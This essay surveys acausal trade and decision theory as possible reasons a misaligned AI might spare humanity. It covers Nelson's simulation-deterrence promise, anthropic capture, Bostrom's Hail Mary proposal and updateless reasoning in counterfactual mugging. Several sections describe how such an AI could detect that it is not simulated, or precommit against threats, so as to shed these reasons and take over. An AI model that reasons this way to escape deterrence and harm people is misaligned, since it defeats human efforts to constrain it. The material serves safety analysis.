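# Acausal trade as a reason for an AI to spare humans, and whether the reason survives learning

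## Acausal trade, and how learning can remove a reason to spare humans

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other. Each agent acts on a prediction of the other's choice, or on a correlation between the other's choice and its own, and both can end up better off than if they had ignored each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. Since 2007, writers on AI risk have used it to ask whether an AI that could wipe out humanity and didn't care about humans might still spare them because of what distant, simulated or merely possible agents would do in return.

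The AI they have in mind is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. That goal doesn't include human survival, so the AI can have only an instrumental reason to spare humans, namely that sparing them would lead to more paperclips.

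An agent loses an instrumental reason for an act when it learns something that makes the act no longer useful to it. For example, *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that an AI bent on maximising its knowledge would have to preserve humanity, because its model of humans could never be as complete as the humans themselves. Even if that is right, the AI needs only a model good enough for its own purposes. Once the next fact about humans is worth less to it than some other use of their land and energy, it no longer has this reason to spare them, even though the humans haven't changed.

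*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that humans are almost never the best means to anything a superintelligence might want. An AI in need of varied advice could design minds that are more varied than human ones and need fewer resources to run. Another page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, argues that an AI that cared about its own history could keep a digital record of how people's atoms used to be arranged. These arguments rest on what seems likely across many possible goals, and a particular AI might have an unusual one. But they explain why interest has turned to reasons for sparing humans that might still hold when an AI has better alternatives.

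### A deal without contact

Two agents, T and S, live so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. Time is the most valuable resource for T's goal, and space is the most valuable for S's. But T lives where space is plentiful and time is short, while S lives where time is plentiful and space is short. Suppose each can produce either one unit of what it wants itself or ten units of what the other wants. Each goal then advances by one unit if both agents work for themselves, and by ten if each works for the other. The outline of this case comes from the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *acausal trade*, and the numbers are illustrative.

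T cannot check that S exists, so it has to reason that agents with goals like S's probably arise somewhere, that some of them end up in S's position, and that a capable one would work through the same problem and help T only if it expected T to help in return. If T puts the chance of such a partner at one in five, helping earns it an expected two units, against one unit for pursuing its own goal, so T should help. If the chance is one in twenty, helping earns an expected half a unit, so T should pursue its own goal.

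If S predicts accurately, T can't keep its own unit and also get S's ten by planning to help and then switching at the last moment. S predicts what T will finally do, including any late switch, and would have withheld its help. Whether this persuades T to help depends on how T makes decisions. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), points out that agents who follow causal decision theory, which ranks acts only by what they bring about, will not cooperate in such cases. Nobody has reason to cooperate with them either, since they would not cooperate in return. Agents who follow evidential decision theory rank acts by the outcomes those acts are evidence for, and two of them can cooperate if they believe they are likely to reach the same decision.

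In acausal trade, as in ordinary trade, the weaker side must offer something the stronger side values enough to make a deal. Humans at the mercy of a hostile AI have very little to offer. A good enough offer would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the descendants of humans in another history where alignment went well, who would reward AIs that leave people alive.

### What the AI might not know

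The AI will usually be unsure whether anyone will give it anything in return for sparing humans. This uncertainty can take several forms, which learning removes in different ways.

Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that observation could settle. Logical uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose output someone is trying to guess. The output may depend on a coin toss the person did not see, which thought alone cannot reveal, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which thought alone can. Standard probability theory handles the coin well but the digit badly, because it assumes an ideal reasoner who knows every consequence of what they know. The paper presents an algorithm that gives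 reasonable probabilities to logical claims before they are worked out, such as about 10% for the claim that some far-off digit of pi is a 7. An AI can reduce its logical uncertainty by computing for longer, without any new observations.

An agent can also be uncertain about its location, meaning that it doesn't know which of several similar situations it is in. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík et al., 2024) cites a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a villain named Dr. Evil learns that his opponents have made a copy of him and given it experiences just like his own. He could know how many such people there are and where each of them is, and still not know which one he is. An AI could be in the same position if it thought it might be in a simulation. It would not know whether it was in the simulation or in base reality, the physical world that nobody is simulating.

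### When sparing humans pays

A small model covers all these cases. With probability p, the AI is in a situation where sparing humans earns it a net benefit b. Otherwise nobody pays, and sparing them costs it c. The situation that pays might be a simulation with generous owners, or a world in which a certain coin landed heads or a certain digit of pi is even. An updating agent, which picks the best act given everything it has learned so far, spares humans when

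pb > (1 − p)c.

Suppose b is 5, c is 1 and p is 1/3. The expected benefit of sparing humans is 5/3 and the expected loss is 2/3, so the AI has an expected net gain of 1. If the AI then learns that it is in the situation where nobody rewards it for sparing humans, p becomes 0, the expected benefit falls to 0 and the expected loss rises to 1. An agent that updates on this information stops sparing humans, even though its goals and the humans are the same as before.

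The AI does not need to be certain for this to happen. Its expected gain and loss are equal when p = c/(b + c), which is 1/6 with these numbers, and any evidence that pushes p below that point removes the reason to spare humans. The less the AI gives up by sparing humans, the further p can fall before the reason disappears. If it gave up a thousandth of what it stood to gain, the reason would last until p fell to about one in a thousand. Between 2022 and 2025, people began to dispute how small this loss is and who would provide the benefit. At p = 0, however, no reward is large enough, because the AI is sure that it will never receive it.

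### Why an ordinary agent looks first

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good explains why an AI in this position has a motive to find out which situation it is in. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should prefer to act on probabilities that rest on more evidence, and Good replied ten years later in a three-page note. Torsell (2024) reconstructs the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and traces its forerunners to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished manuscript by Frank Ramsey.

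The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that chooses now must settle on one act to cover every possibility. An agent that first makes a free observation can choose the best act for each result it might see. The sum of the best values, result by result, is at least as large as the best total that any single act can reach:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

where f(j, k) is the value of act j if the observation gives result k, weighted by the probability of that result. The two sides are equal only if some one act is best whatever the agent sees. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. If it can pick the best tax regime for Alabama, the best for Alaska and so on, it will do at least as well as if it had to impose one regime on the whole country.

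In the model, an AI that chooses without knowing which of three cases it is in will spare humans, for an expected gain of 1. An AI that finds out first will spare them only in the one case where it gains 5 by doing so, for an expected gain of 5/3. The difference, 2/3, is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning a fact before it chooses. All of it comes from the AI no longer sparing humans where nobody rewards it for doing so. The humans' chance of survival falls from certainty to one in three.

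This does not depend on what the AI ultimately wants. Tarsney notes that earlier writers have proposed information as one of the goals that are useful for a very wide range of final goals. So by default, one should expect a capable AI to gather information before it decides.

### Where the theorem stops

Good's proof assumes that making the observation uses up nothing the agent values, including time and other opportunities. It also assumes, as Ahmed and Salow stress, that the observation does not change anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms (1990) illustrates a breach of this second condition with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he makes it useless by lighting it early to check that it is dry.

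*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond. The condition that matters for sparing humans is that other agents' behavior must not depend on whether the agent makes the observation or on how it would use what it learned.

A predictor breaks that condition. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from the 1960s, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with $1,000 in plain view. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, and assumes that the predictions remain accurate for people who get this offer. An agent who follows evidential decision theory will refuse, because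 after looking the agent would take both boxes regardless of what was inside, and that would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Causal reasoners can also expect to do worse by learning. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes an agent that must take either a black box or a white one and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has no bearing on the boxes, which a reliable predictor has already filled. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it will conclude that she foresaw this and take the black box, which beforehand has an expected value of only 50 cents.

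The same thing can happen in the model. Suppose that whoever provides the reward of 5 can predict the AI, and rewards only an AI that would also spare humans in the situation where there is no reward. An AI that looks first and acts on what it finds would not spare humans in that situation, so it receives nothing in either one and its expected gain is 0. An AI that spares humans regardless still has an expected gain of 1. Looking now lowers the AI's expected gain by 1, whereas before, looking raised it by 2/3.

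### How a reason could outlast learning

A reason to spare humans could survive in three ways. First, the AI might never learn the fact in question. The digit of pi may lie too far out for any computer to reach, or the simulation may be too good for any test to expose. Then p stays at 1/3, and even an updating agent keeps sparing humans. This is a demanding assumption, because the AI is likely to be much better than humans at finding things out, and even partial evidence would remove the reason if it lowered p below 1/6.

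Alternatively, the AI could bind itself before it learns. While p is still 1/3, it changes its own code so that it can never harm humans, and the change stays in force when p later falls to 0. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) relies on this approach. The AI needs a motive to bind itself early, because if it could first check whether it is in a simulation and still collect the reward, checking would be worth 5/3 to it and binding only 1. Matolcsi therefore refuses the reward to any AI that starts checking before it has bound itself.

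The remaining possibility is that the AI chooses from its prior, the probabilities it held before it learned which situation it was in. Such an agent is called updateless. It follows the policy that looked best from the prior, even after it has learned more. Judged from the prior, sparing humans in both situations is worth 1. Once the AI knows that nobody will give it anything in return, the same policy leaves it worse off by 1, but an updateless AI still follows it. Between 2009 and 2016, researchers explored such choices through counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay after a coin has landed the wrong way.

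Updatelessness would not protect humans by itself. If the payer rewarded every AI that spared humans in the situation with the reward, regardless of what it would have done in the other, the best policy from the prior would be to spare them only in the rewarded situation, for an expected payoff of 5/3. An updateless AI spares humans in both situations only if it gives enough weight to someone who predicts its whole policy and rewards it only for sparing them in both. If the fact is a digit of pi, the AI must also be logically updateless, meaning that it declines to act on a calculation it has already done.

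## 2007 to 2014: rewards and punishments from possible simulators

In 2007, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Rolf Nelson proposed a way for people to influence a dangerous AI that did not yet exist. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi reports knowing of no earlier version of the idea.

Nelson described two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all goes well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. To do this, it is about to turn the whole Earth into computers, which will kill everyone. Nelson assumed that nothing anyone did before 2040 could make the good future more likely.

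People could still make a public promise about what they would do if the good future came. Around 2050, they would ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI from the other future, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and to run it until it believed it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy chose to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it finished calculating C. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly and found a harmless way to calculate C, they would let it finish.

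The rogue AI in the bad future has read the internet, so it knows about the promise. It can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, because both have the same experiences. If it is the copy and attacks humanity, it will lose the only thing it wants.

The people who would have to keep the promise already live in the good future and gain nothing by keeping it. Nelson later listed this among the plan's weaknesses in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). Those people might lose the desire to follow through, or do so in a trivial way that would deter nobody. In a broader version, the Open Promise, the friendly AI would choose the best promise that people could have made, and people would then carry it out. Nelson had tried to keep the burden small by limiting the promise to about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and ruling out anything they considered blatantly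 unethical. Nelson thought the promise worth making even if it only cut the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

### How much doubt the AI needs

The proposal drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that at least one of three things is true. Almost all civilizations at humanity's stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost all civilizations that can run them choose not to, or almost all people with experiences like ours are in simulations. The argument doesn't show which is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom gives a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation.

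Nelson's promise would add simulations whose owners were known to want the AI to let humans live. Nelson conceded that no human would give in to such a promise, but thought an AI might reason differently. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on a blog about the proposal, Nelson noted that Elga had reached a similar conclusion about Dr. Evil and his copy. Elga thought that Dr. Evil should let his enemies deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this.

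Nelson's blog also gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them will succeed and the other will build a rogue AI by mistake, but nobody knows which, so they toss a coin for the job. Beforehand, they announce that if the competent one wins, the friendly AI will run the rogue AI in a simulation and show it exactly what it would have seen had the coin landed the other way. The friendly AI will cut off the rogue AI's reward unless it leaves people reasonable freedom.

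The rogue AI expects a payoff of 1 if it takes over the real world and disregards everyone in it, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves people reasonable freedom. If q is the probability that it is in the simulation, disregarding people has an expected payoff of 1 − q, because the AI would get nothing in the simulation. Leaving people free has a payoff of 0.999 whether or not the AI is in the simulation, so it leaves them free whenever q is above 0.001. The earlier model gives the same threshold, with a net benefit b of 0.999 and a cost c of 0.001.

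Nelson's rogue AI is a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit in the program. Apart from the result of the coin toss, the two hypotheses differ mainly in how they locate the AI in the world. One might locate it as the first powerful AI ever to exist, and the other as the second. The simulation hypothesis could be almost ten digits longer and still deter the AI, since ten halvings reduce a probability to about a thousandth.

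So the AI's reason to spare humans depends mostly on its uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation, although in Nelson's example the AI also doesn't know an ordinary fact, how the coin landed.

### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called this predicament anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, defines it as an AI thinking it might be in a simulation and so trying to behave in ways the simulators will reward. The AI only has to guess which behavior most simulators would favor, and no one has to have promised it anything. If it expects them to reward cooperation with its makers, it may cooperate even when it could take over the world.

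Bostrom thought the effect would depend on what the AI wanted. An AI might be 90% sure that it is in a simulation, where good behavior would earn it a million paperclips. If it is in base reality instead, it could make 10³⁰ paperclips by taking over. If it values every paperclip equally, the 10% chance of 10³⁰ far outweighs the 90% chance of a million, so it acts almost as if the simulation didn't exist. An AI that wants only 45 paperclips, and would count simulated ones, could get all of them in either place. Cooperating gives it at least a 90% chance of success, compared with 10% for taking over.

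Nelson's rogue AI is easy to satisfy in this way, because C is a finite calculation and a simulated AI can really complete it. Nelson's later list includes the harder case of an AI that values resources in proportion to the share of the cosmos it controls. Such an AI might lose more from even a small change in its behavior than humans would be willing to give it in return. In 2024, Matolcsi proposed a scheme to address this problem by giving the AI planets outside the simulation.

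The AI must also take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. Nelson pointed out that the AI's makers might build in an axiom that its world is real, or that it might have goals that nothing inside a simulation could fulfill. It might also destroy the world before it considered simulations.

### How the AI could find out

An AI that is merely unsure whether it is in a simulation has a reason to investigate. It could look for places where the physics of its world seems simplified, though simulators who control everything it sees might hide these or even edit its memory. A large world would be harder to fake. Bostrom noted that anthropic capture applies especially to young superintelligences, because simulating an AI that uses a small part of one planet takes far less computation than simulating one that has spread between galaxies. Matolcsi likewise expects an AI to become steadily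 more confident that it is in base reality as it expands.

Suppose nine in ten AIs in this position are in simulations, so the AI starts with q at 0.9. Suppose also that only one simulation in 10,000 keeps running after the AI has filled a hundred star systems with computers. An AI that gets that far should put the odds that it is in a simulation at 9 to 10,000, which lowers q to about 0.0009. This is below the threshold of 0.001 in Nelson's example, so the AI is no longer deterred. Simulators might save money by faking the distant computers, but the AI could test for this by giving those computers problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check.

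The AI in Bostrom's account is therefore likely to lose its reason to cooperate as it grows. It can leave humans alone while it builds elsewhere and reconsider once it knows more. Nelson's promise offers more protection because it requires the AI to commit itself by rewriting its code. But Nelson set no deadline for the rewrite, so a patient AI could investigate before committing. Matolcsi's scheme later tried to fix this problem.

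### Simulators who want the opposite

If an AI should consider one possible simulator, it should presumably consider others, and some of them might reward it for killing humans. In his 2012 list, Nelson acknowledged that other simulation arguments could "completely overwhelm" the one about deterrence and leave the AI's behavior hard to predict or influence. If friendly and hostile simulators are equally likely and offer equally large rewards, their incentives cancel out, leaving only what the AI would give up by sparing humans.

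This can be added to the earlier model. Let s be the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose owners give it a net benefit b for sparing humans, and r the probability that the owners would take away the same amount for sparing them. The AI spares humans if

(s − r)b > (1 − s − r)c.

Suppose b is 5 and c is 1, as before, while s is 0.3 and r is 0.1. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.6, so the AI still spares them. If r rises to 0.2, both sides equal 0.5 and the AI no longer has a reason to spare them, even though friendly simulators are still more likely than hostile ones.

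The usual reply is that the two kinds of simulator are far from equally likely. Simulators need a motive to recreate Earth at the moment when its inhabitants build a powerful AI. Matolcsi argues that the descendants of humans, or of a species like them, would have a motive at least as strong as an unaligned AI's, and probably stronger. They would also have an obvious reason to want the humans spared. An unaligned AI that ran such simulations would probably be indifferent to humans, and might reward behavior that had nothing to do with them. Only simulators who wanted humans dead would cancel out those who wanted them spared.

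A public promise also helps here, because the AI can read it as evidence of what at least some people would do if their civilization survived. The AI has no comparable evidence about what hypothetical aliens want. This is a good reason to think s is larger than r, but it doesn't show that s is large enough, since the AI must still estimate how many civilizations survive, how many keep such promises and how many simulations they run.

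Very large rewards could change the AI's decision even if hostile simulators were rare. One reader of Nelson's blog pointed out that a tiny chance of an infinite payoff, in base reality or in some unusual kind of simulation, could outweigh every ordinary reward. An AI with a limit on how much it can value any outcome would not have this problem.

### Threats and offers

Nelson called the proposal deterrence and spoke of punishing the AI as well as rewarding it. An AI might treat the two very differently. Suppose it will get 10 if nobody interferes. Under a threat, it might get 9 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. Under an offer, it might get 12 if it agrees and still get 10 if it refuses.

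Once the threat is in place, complying is better than refusing. But if the person making the threat can predict that the AI will refuse, setting up the threat would only waste resources. An AI that reliably refuses threats can therefore expect to keep its 10, while one that gives in invites threats and ends up with 9. Refusing offers has no such advantage, because the person making the offer goes elsewhere and the AI misses the chance of 12.

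Nelson's 2012 list includes an AI with a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. Critics of the proposal suggested that a rogue AI could adopt such a policy before it first looked at the outside world, by making itself unable to understand the threat. If humans later simulated it, their threat would have no effect. Others answered that humans could resolve to run the simulation anyway. In Nelson's example, an AI that disabled itself would get 1 − q instead of 0.999, so it would do worse if q were above 0.001. Each side does better if the other treats its commitment as fixed, and the proposal doesn't determine which side will prevail.

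Whether Nelson's promise is a threat depends on the AI's goal. An AI that cares only about its own success would prefer that nobody had made the promise, because it could then have been sure of getting 1, and now it can be sure of at most 0.999. But an AI that wants C calculated in as many possible futures as it can might welcome the promise. Nobody in the good future would otherwise have a reason to calculate C, so for this AI the arrangement is much closer to a trade.

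Matolcsi's version is more clearly an offer. A cooperative AI gets more than it gives up, and an AI that refuses may still get a server to run on. Matolcsi argues that, with most goals, an AI would be glad that someone had created the simulated copies. A policy of refusing threats gives it no reason to refuse the offer. An AI could still have a rule against letting anyone influence it by rewards or punishments, a possibility Nelson raised in 2007, but the rule would also make it miss good deals.

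### The Hail Mary

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Bostrom also considered giving an AI a direct motive to do what distant superintelligences would want. The proposal, named after a long, desperate pass in American football, is a fallback for designers who can't work out how to give an AI human values. They might instead have it follow other AIs that probably exist somewhere in the universe or beyond it, in the hope that some of these have values close to human ones.

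In an early version, the AI would copy whatever structures it believed alien superintelligences built. It would rarely know their exact form, so its designers would have to define what counted as a good approximation. By a crude physical measure, a large human might be closer to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small human. Another version avoids this problem by having the AI predict what program the alien superintelligences would tell it to run if they knew its situation. It acts only on these predictions and never contacts them.

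The 2014 paper adds a version based on acausal trade. Designers make their AI want every region of the universe the size of the one we can observe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular small data file. The AI can easily make its own cookie but can't make the distant ones. Alien AIs can make those with very few resources, and in return the AI gives them some influence over what it does. Alien AIs that care about humans can use that influence to have it help the people around it.

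Bostrom suggests adding this desire to whatever other goal the designers try to give the AI. If U₁ measures success at the main goal and U₂ is the share of alien AIs that make a cookie, the AI could maximize

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

when U₁ is zero or more. Here γ sets how much the cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them even if U₁ is zero. If the designers fail and U₁ turns out to measure paperclips, the AI will still want to please the aliens.

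Suppose this AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies and γ is 0.1. Persuading another 1% of alien AIs to make a cookie raises its total utility by about 0.1%, so it would give up as many as 10⁸ galaxies to do so. Bostrom gives the figure as 10⁹, ten times what the formula gives. He assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains from the trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. Under these assumptions, humans would still get about 100 galaxies with the corrected figure of 10⁸.

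The trade needs partners who can identify the cookie, and it is hard to choose one that attracts only friendly partners. A cookie based on the human genome would not single out AIs built by human-like species, even though those AIs could find the genome in their own history. A universe large enough to contain another species with human DNA would also contain AIs that want cookies based on almost every other plausible genome, so an alien AI could make nearly any of these and find a trading partner. Partners might also leave the work to each other. If alien AIs were going to make the right cookie anyway, the AI would have no reason to give them anything for it. Bostrom suggests that the AI should value only cookies that others make specifically to trade with it.

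This AI would keep its motive even if it learned that it was in base reality, because the motive doesn't depend on its location. Its uncertainty is about which other superintelligences exist, what they want and whether they will trade. Better predictions of what they want would help it follow their wishes more closely, although it could still discover that it had no suitable partners. The protection requires partial success in alignment, since someone must first have given the AI the desire for cookies. Bostrom thought that an ordinary paperclip maximizer might gain nothing from acausal trade, for instance if it valued only the paperclips it made itself.

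## 2009 to 2016: paying after the coin has landed, from physical coins to mathematical ones

An AI that has no built-in desire for cookies and is sure it is in base reality would need another reason to spare humans. It might have one if it were willing to give something up for a reward even after learning that the reward isn't coming. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, asked whether this could make sense.

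Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people's choices accurately, says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 and offers nothing in return. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

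while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying is simply a loss of $100. Someone who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but in the puzzle nobody hears of the game until the coin has landed. Nesov also rules out two ordinary reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, and the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel histories of quantum mechanics, so there is no large population of other selves collecting the $10,000.

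In the earlier model, b is $10,000, c is $100, and p falls from 1/2 to 0 when the coin lands. An updating agent would agree before the toss to pay, then refuse once the coin had landed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential reasoners both have this inconsistency, which gives an AI of either kind an incentive to rewrite itself. An updateless AI doesn't need to, because it keeps following the policy that was worth $4,950 on average before the toss.

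Readers of the puzzle looked for similar everyday cases. In one, a lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. A man is out when the seller calls, so a friend spends $100 on a ticket for him and picks the losing one. Several readers thought the man should repay his friend. But repaying also preserves the friendship and encourages future favors, as another reader pointed out, while paying Omega does neither.

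A symmetrical game favors payers more clearly. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead either way, and people who always refuse get nothing. In the original game, though, a payer who sees tails ends up $100 poorer than someone who refuses.

Another reader imagined a rival, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If n is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, payers expect (1 − n) × $4,950 and refusers expect n × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if n is below about 33%. An updateless AI faces the same problem with simulators who would reward it for killing humans. It has to weigh them by their prior probability, even if it later becomes sure they don't exist.

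### A choice among policies

Five months after Nesov's puzzle, Wei Dai proposed a general method for such cases, later known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai modeled an agent as a program, S, that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns a choice. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. S's choice for a given input determines the output everywhere S runs on that input, including inside a predictor's model of S.

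The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a weight, and looks for the output with the best results across all of them. Observations never reduce a world's weight to zero. Suppose the AI starts the coin game with $100. If it pays when asked, it has $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The AI must also judge how well Omega predicts it, but with these sums, paying is better if Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

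Dai soon found a flaw in the theory. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each $10 if, without talking, one chooses option A and the other chooses option B. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer A to B, and if both break the tie in the same way, they get nothing. In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent first picks a whole policy, a rule matching actions to observations, such as "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B", and then carries out its own part. In this version, the best agent is the one whose policy looks best from its prior.

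Such an agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, just as ordinary updating would. The two methods differ only when the agent's choice in one situation affects what it gets in another.

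An updateless AI that had defeated humanity could therefore still give weight to a world in which humans had the power to reward it. But it isn't obvious why an AI should care what looked best before it learned anything, and critics raised this objection between 2019 and 2024. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats these choices as cooperation with one's past self. Such cooperation is easier to accept as a kind of loyalty than as a rule of rationality, and a misaligned AI might not have that loyalty.

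### From a coin to a digit of pi

Dai's theory relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for beliefs about what each choice would lead to, and left open how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics. Nesov took up that question a few weeks later in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega now says it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone willing to pay on an even digit.

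To someone who hasn't calculated the digit, the sums are the same as before. But Omega's job is harder, because it has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. Suppose the game uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and Omega needs to know whether the agent would have paid if that digit had been even. A crafty agent might follow the rule "pay if the digit is odd". Its program would pay when run, although it wouldn't pay if the digit were even. To catch this, Nesov's Omega finds the place in the program that holds the result of the calculation, changes "odd" to "even", and runs the rest. The altered program keeps its money, so the agent gets no reward.

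One reader asked what Omega would do if the game depended on whether 1 is even. A program relies on such a basic fact in many places, and different ways of altering the program would give different answers, so there may be no fact about what the agent would have done. Nesov thought that altering the program would be harder in this case but no different in principle. The reader suggested that Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even. This has a definite answer, because Omega can run the agent's unaltered program with that message as input.

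As a side effect, altering the program could make even an updating agent pay. An agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or whether it is a copy that Omega has tampered with. If it thinks these equally likely, and cares about what its original receives, it should expect to gain $4,950 by paying. Its uncertainty about pi has become uncertainty about whether it is the original or the copy, so this reason to pay lasts only until it becomes confident that it is the original.

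### Giving away a universe

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) describes a case with higher stakes. Omega tells an AI that wants paperclips that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore put it in charge of a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put an AI that wants staples in charge of a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple AI now asks for control, arguing that before either AI knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over whatever universe they received, since this gave each a one-half chance of 10²⁰ of what it wanted instead of a one-half chance of 10¹⁰.

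This is close to the position of humans who have lost control to an AI. The staple AI has nothing left to offer, and the paperclip AI knows it will never need the favor returned. One commenter argued that an informed winner should therefore keep everything, but then noticed that if both sides reason this way, each expects to do far worse than if both had ignored the digit. The commenter wavered between the two views.

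Dai wondered how far this reasoning should go. If an AI should honor a deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also honor one it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

### The AI that writes its successor

The best-known argument for paying came out of this discussion, in Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Suppose an AI can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, and someone asks it to write a successor that can. The successor will play Omega's game, and the AI will receive any winnings and bear any losses.

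Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so a successor that worked out the digit and paid only if it was odd would never pay. The AI therefore only has to decide whether its successor pays when Omega asks. If it does, the AI wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each possibility a 50% chance expects to gain $4,950 from this bet, so it should take it. It will write a successor that pays, even though the successor will be able to prove that the digit is even.

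Slepnev adds a principle from earlier work on decision theory, that an agent should always do what it would have committed itself to do. An AI that follows this principle should pay even if it never had a chance to write a successor. It would have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements, a "logical prior", and use them for such choices even after it had worked out the answers.

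The first part of the argument is much stronger than the second. Even an AI that updates would write the paying successor, as long as Omega's prediction depended on what it wrote and it acted before it knew the digit. If it already knew that the digit was even when it first considered the offer, it would write a successor that refuses. The general principle is harder to defend. One reader asked whether agents who always keep such commitments do at least as well as everyone else, and others replied that they don't, because they could be in a universe that penalizes committing.

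*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an AI might refuse to calculate certain things and rely instead on a logical prior inherited from its creators, who couldn't calculate them. It would still work out a digit of pi if someone offered it a simple bet on that digit. Good's theorem applies to a simple bet but not to Omega's game, because the game's terms depend on what the AI would have done if the answer had been different. An AI that got its goals by accident in training might not have inherited such a prior.

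### Paying for a world where 2 + 2 = 5

Slepnev found the conclusion startling, because the AI seems to make sacrifices for copies of itself in a world where arithmetic is false. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the millionth digit of pi could never have been odd if it is even.

One commenter used Dai's theory to explain why this might matter. When an updateless agent sees a coin land tails, it learns where it is among the worlds it cares about, but it still cares about the world where the coin landed heads. When it works out a digit of pi, it learns that one of those worlds was impossible, so nobody there can benefit from its payment. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should refuse to pay in the second case.

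Another reader saw no real difference between the two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who hasn't solved the problem is equally ignorant of the combination and the contents, so treating the two differently when betting would be odd. This is a good reason to use probabilities for both, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should keep acting on those probabilities after opening the safe.

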